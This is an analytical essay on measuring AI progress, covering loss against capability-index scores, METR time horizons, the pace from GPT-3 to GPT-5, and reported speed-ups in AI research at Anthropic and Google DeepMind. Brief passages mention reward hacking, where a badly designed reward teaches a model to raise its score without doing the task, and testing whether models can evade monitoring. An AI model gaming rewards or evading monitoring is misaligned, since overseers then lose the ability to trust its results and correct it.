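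In December 2026, Kaplan of Anthropic used OpenAI's own figures to show how much this stage matters. He matched the losses that OpenAI had just published with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the figures as IT之家 reported them:

| Model | Kind of model | Base model's loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answers directly | 0.904 | 127 |
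| o1 | Reasoning | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Answers directly | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. On Epoch AI's public version of the index, whose scores may differ slightly, GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Despite its lower loss, GPT-4.5 scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o and lower than both reasoning models.

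Anthropic's models had a similar history. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that losses are comparable only within each company, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure them on different text.

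In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. This is the most natural explanation, but the 22 points don't measure its effect exactly. The index is weighted towards mathematics and reasoning, where answers are easiest to check and this training helps most. An index with more writing and judgement would probably show a smaller gain. The reasoning models also write far more before they answer, so part of their lead comes from using more compute for each question. Nearly equal losses also don't prove that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 started from the same base model.

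The comparison is still hard to explain without a large contribution from post-training, and the timing is also consistent with one. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell only slowly until early 2026, while Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

Kaplan concluded that a model's loss tends to set a lower limit on its ability, but no upper limit. If Pachocki's proposed limits were based on loss alone, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Limiting loss alone could also lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task. Kaplan would therefore put more weight on tests of the finished model, including whether it can evade monitoring.

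Post-training could raise a model's score at the same loss either by drawing out ability it already had or by creating new ability, so neither Kaplan's figures nor the slow fall in loss before 2026 can show which happened. OpenAI's experience with open mathematical problems is more informative. The company already had reasoning models but waited a long time for the breakthroughs, which came only with a better base model. OpenAI was also improving its post-training over the same period, so the lower loss may not be the only cause. But the long wait suggests that reasoning training could draw only limited ability out of the earlier base models, and that the hardest problems needed a better one.

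## What the pace from one generation to the next shows

GPT-4 was a large improvement on GPT-3, and many forecasts assume that later models will keep improving at a similar pace. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the first full generation since GPT-4 and so the first chance to test that assumption.

### GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-4 to GPT-5

No ordinary exam can measure both the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4 scored 42.5 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, but GPT-5 had no room for such a gain, because o3 had already reached 93%. On HumanEval, the small reasoning model o4-mini had reached 99%. Epoch AI therefore used different tests for each period, choosing benchmarks that people in AI cited widely at the time, particularly those on which the older model had struggled. The tests for GPT-5 included difficult competition mathematics and GPQA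 Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both made large gains over the older models on these tests.

This way of choosing tests makes large gains likely. A test that the older model mostly failed leaves plenty of room for improvement, and people tend to cite a test when new models are making progress on it. The comparison is good evidence that each model could do things its predecessor couldn't, but weak evidence that the two improvements were equally large. Epoch AI itself called the approach naive. It had no scores for the original GPT-4 on some of the newer tests, so it used later versions, one from April 2024. This substitution probably makes GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was.

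A better comparison needs one scale that covers both very weak and very strong models, such as the time horizon. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find out how long each one takes a person, it pays skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. The shortest tasks take seconds and the longest take more than a working day.

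An AI model then attempts every task six times, with tools that let it run programs. METR checks the attempts for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\bigl(\beta \log_2 (h/t)\bigr)$$

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes. If β were 0.6, GPT-5 would succeed on 77% of tasks that take a person 34 minutes and on 23% of tasks that take nine hours.

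The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every two-hour task.

The table shows horizons for some OpenAI models, as Epoch AI lists them, with the models' scores on its capability index.

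| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95% interval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 4 to 15 seconds | No score |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5 to 9.7 minutes | 126 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 12 to 41 minutes | 136 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes | 46 to 163 minutes | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 67 to 271 minutes | 150 |

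GPT-4 came out 33.5 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came out 28.8 months after GPT-4. The time the horizon took to double was therefore

$$\frac{33.5}{\log_2 36} = 6.5 \text{ months} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{28.8}{\log_2 25} = 6.2 \text{ months}$$

GPT-5's gain was smaller, but OpenAI reached it sooner, so the average pace was almost the same.

The pace increased over the period that average covers. The horizon doubled about every 9 months from GPT-4 to o1-preview, and about every 4 months from o1-preview to GPT-5. These rates are rough because each depends on only two models, but they suggest that most of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came in the last year before GPT-5.

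### Why GPT-5 looked like a small step

Many people were disappointed with GPT-5, partly because they compared it with the models they had been using rather than with GPT-4. On the index, o3, released four months before GPT-5, had already gained 21 of the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. There were also intermediate models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but most people had never used a language model before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They encountered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than four months apart.

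Scores on the familiar tests also had little room left to rise. A model that goes from 93% to 95% on an exam looks much the same as before, even if it can now finish tasks that take a person two hours. On GPT-5's first day, the part of ChatGPT that routes questions to either a fast model or a reasoning model broke down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was.

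The name GPT-5 had raised expectations because earlier whole-number versions had used far more training compute than their predecessors. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was probably an attempt at GPT-5. OpenAI was under pressure because people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023 and Anthropic's models were better at programming. Giving a model the size of GPT-4.5 the same post-training as GPT-5 would have taken more time and more experiments.

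GPT-4 came from a much larger training run, while GPT-5 was one of a series of frequent releases, the one OpenAI chose to give a new number. This difference weakens any argument that measures progress by version number. Measuring progress per year avoids the problem.

### The claims that scaling had ended

Some had been saying for months that progress in language models was slowing, and GPT-5's reception seemed to confirm it. In November 2024, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, later released as GPT-4.5, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a conference talk that December, he argued that pretraining in its current form would end because there is only one internet to train on. A week after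 GPT-5's release, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

Sutskever was partly right about pretraining. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models barely improved in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and late 2025, but that was in part because developers had mostly stopped scaling. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-4.5, which was much larger, scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, a substantial gain for a model that didn't reason at length before answering.

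The broader claim, that AI as a whole had stopped improving much, was wrong. Reasoning models were already raising scores when the claim became popular. The best index score rose from 137 in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 and 162 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The narrower claim also proved wrong in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply again. People who tracked only the size of new models missed the improvement in post-training, much of which didn't show up in exam scores either.

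### Evidence of a speed-up since 2024

If progress has sped up, a forecast based on the average pace since GPT-3 will be too low. Epoch AI estimates that the best index score rose by 6 points a year among models that answer directly and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a change on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, including a single straight line, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted later models' results. On the index, the time horizon and a combined score for mathematics, two separate lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data weren't enough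 to determine the exact growth rate.

Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and have no outside tools. Companies haven't trained their models for that situation, which may be why progress stayed steady. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. Still, the result adds to the reasons for caution about generalising, because the three measures on which progress sped up lean towards mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

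Progress on the public index seems to have sped up once, around the arrival of reasoning models. The best score rose about 15 points a year both in the eleven months before GPT-5 and in the ten months after it. Epoch AI's trend line, based on data collected on 1 September 2026, also correctly predicted the score of one later model. The line gives between 165 and 166 for that month, and GPT-6 Astra, released later in September, scored 166.

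The time horizon can no longer reliably show the pace from one generation to the next, because the newest models succeed at too many of the tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4.8 hours, but the confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20. METR (2026) then enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By February 2026, METR reported that even the larger collection was nearly saturated. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

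The timing of METR's warning suggests that time horizons were doubling faster than every four months. If horizons had kept doubling about every six months from GPT-5's level, the best models would have reached 16 hours around January 2027. At one doubling every four months, they would have got there in the summer of 2026, but METR needed the warning even earlier.

### What METR found at Anthropic

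In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR looked for a more recent speed-up inside one company. Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. The researchers also interviewed about 15 staff members.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the main results (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). On Anthropic's own version of the capability index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was more cautious, with a speed-up of about 2 times, though it said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research now accounted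 for most of the speed-up. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report METR's caveats that the speed-up may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that Anthropic's data may understate its earlier progress.

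Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5 in June 2026. That is a speed-up of 1.7 times, close to METR's figure. But Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5, while Fable 5 was slightly ahead of every OpenAI model, so some of the gain was catching up. That is why Anthropic could speed up while the best score from any company kept rising at the same rate. The result also depends heavily on the end point, since the next version, Fable 5.1, scored only a few points more in the autumn.

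The measured pace also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Mythos looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index. Outside estimates on Epoch AI's index put the same model on the existing trend. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long tasks, while Epoch AI's gives more weight to mathematics. Anthropic's progress may therefore have sped up most in the areas it prioritizes.

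### What Google DeepMind reported

Google DeepMind had come to a different conclusion about itself three weeks earlier, when its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant speed-up of its AI research as a whole. The figures come from *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company put down to more investment and computing power. AI wrote over 75% of the company's production code, but people had to correct or complete about 88% of the changes.

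These figures conflict less with METR's than the headlines suggest. An increase from 0.091 to 0.118 is a speed-up of 1.3 times, the bottom of the range that METR thought plausible for Anthropic. Half a year of data is too little to distinguish such an increase from chance, so Google DeepMind's result is not evidence that nothing changed. The companies also used different tests, and Anthropic may have benefited more from using AI in its research.

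Google DeepMind's report is evidence against the idea that every leading developer has doubled its speed. So far, the evidence for a second speed-up after the one in 2024 comes mainly from one company, and the public index doesn't show it.

### From trend to forecast

GPT-5's time horizon is 137 minutes. If the horizon keeps doubling every 6.3 months, the average from GPT-3 to GPT-5, it would reach a working month of 167 hours by about November 2028. If it doubles every 4.1 months, as it did from o1-preview to GPT-5, it would reach 167 hours by about September 2027.

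Such a forecast matters only if the time horizon tracks useful ability. It also depends on whatever has driven progress continuing and on no new obstacles arising.

The best reason to doubt that these measures track useful ability is that real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear rules for success. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent models that passed the automatic tests. Models also do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. METR measures how long tasks take humans by timing contractors who are new to the project, so an experienced employee may finish a "two-hour" task much faster. The models in Epoch AI's test of real work also fell short of the standard for employees. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading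 It* objected early on that people had wrongly taken METR's first study as proof that AI would replace most workers within five years.

The usual reply is that messy tasks shorten the time horizon but don't slow its growth. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons. If the horizon for messy work were a tenth of the measured one, it would be 3.3 doublings behind, or less than two years at the average pace. This reply is good if the gap stays constant, but the gap will grow if companies mostly improve their models on tasks that a program can check. The WeirdML result is a small sign that this can happen.

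Wide error bars are a lesser problem. They make the comparison of one jump with the next much less certain than the long trend. If the true horizons were at opposite ends of their intervals, the doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 could be anywhere from 4 to 10 months. Over the whole period from GPT-3 to GPT-5, the horizon grew so much, about 900-fold, that the same assumptions give a range of only 5 to 8 months.

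The logarithmic scale is harder to defend. GPT-5's gain in time horizon was smaller than GPT-4's as a ratio (25-fold compared with 36-fold) but much larger in minutes (132 compared with 5). Neither measure is the true one, so the claim that the two jumps were about equal depends partly on the choice of scale. METR defends the logarithmic scale because an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line in minutes. That justifies using the scale to forecast horizons, but it doesn't show that each doubling is equally valuable. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may matter more or less to an employer than going from one-week to two-week tasks.

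**Will the causes continue?** The causes of the trend have changed over time. Larger training runs contributed most to GPT-4, and reinforcement learning contributed much to o3 and GPT-5. In 2026, pretraining loss began to fall again, which also contributed. A sceptic can reasonably say that the trend is therefore a series of lucky breaks, each of which runs out.

Reinforcement learning is an example of how this could happen. Before September 2024, developers typically used about a hundredth as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, they could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate it would match pretraining compute after eight months, and every further increase would then require much more total compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected such growth could last little more than a year.

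A year later, the index was still following its trend line. Epoch AI had also predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs, and GPT-6 Astra's use of over 100,000 chips is consistent with that. New causes of progress have replaced old ones before, which is some evidence that they will again, because companies look for them with growing budgets and now with the help of AI. But this supports a forecast only as long as those budgets and that help keep growing.

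METR looked for bottlenecks to progress at Anthropic and found no convincing evidence of any that would take effect within 12 months, whether in ideas, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It also admitted that its view had changed several times as new details came in, so it may have missed some. Most forecasts about AI look much further ahead than 12 months.

One bottleneck may already be visible in the difference between individual productivity and overall progress. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the company's progress only doubled in speed. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

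$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/12} = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 0.55$$

Even instant results on that 55% would raise the overall speed to only 2.2 times the original. Much faster progress would require AI to take over more of the remaining work, such as choosing research directions and finding out why a training run went wrong. People still lead on both at Google DeepMind.

Self-reports are an unreliable basis for such calculations. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, participants typically said that AI had made them three times as fast, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Controlled trials have become difficult too. METR found its second trial with programmers hard to interpret, because the tasks and developers it left out may be the ones that AI helps most. If the true gain in productivity is closer to threefold than twelvefold, AI must already be speeding up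 a larger share of the work, so there is less remaining work that could contain an undetected bottleneck.

The share of the work that AI speeds up could also grow quickly. At 80%, with the same 12-fold gain, the overall speed would be 3.75 times the original. METR wrote that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might. In October 2026, the company Gladstone AI interviewed staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who expected full recursive self-improvement within 3 to 12 months. If they are right, progress will be faster than the trend and the forecast will be wrong.

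Progress could also slow if people choose to slow it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. Congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI. Trends in past scores give no basis for predicting whether such efforts will succeed.

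All three assumptions are much safer over a few months than over several years. Epoch AI extends its own trend only to 1 January 2027, when the line reaches 170. Epoch's 90% interval for a model that set a new record on that date is 166 to 176.
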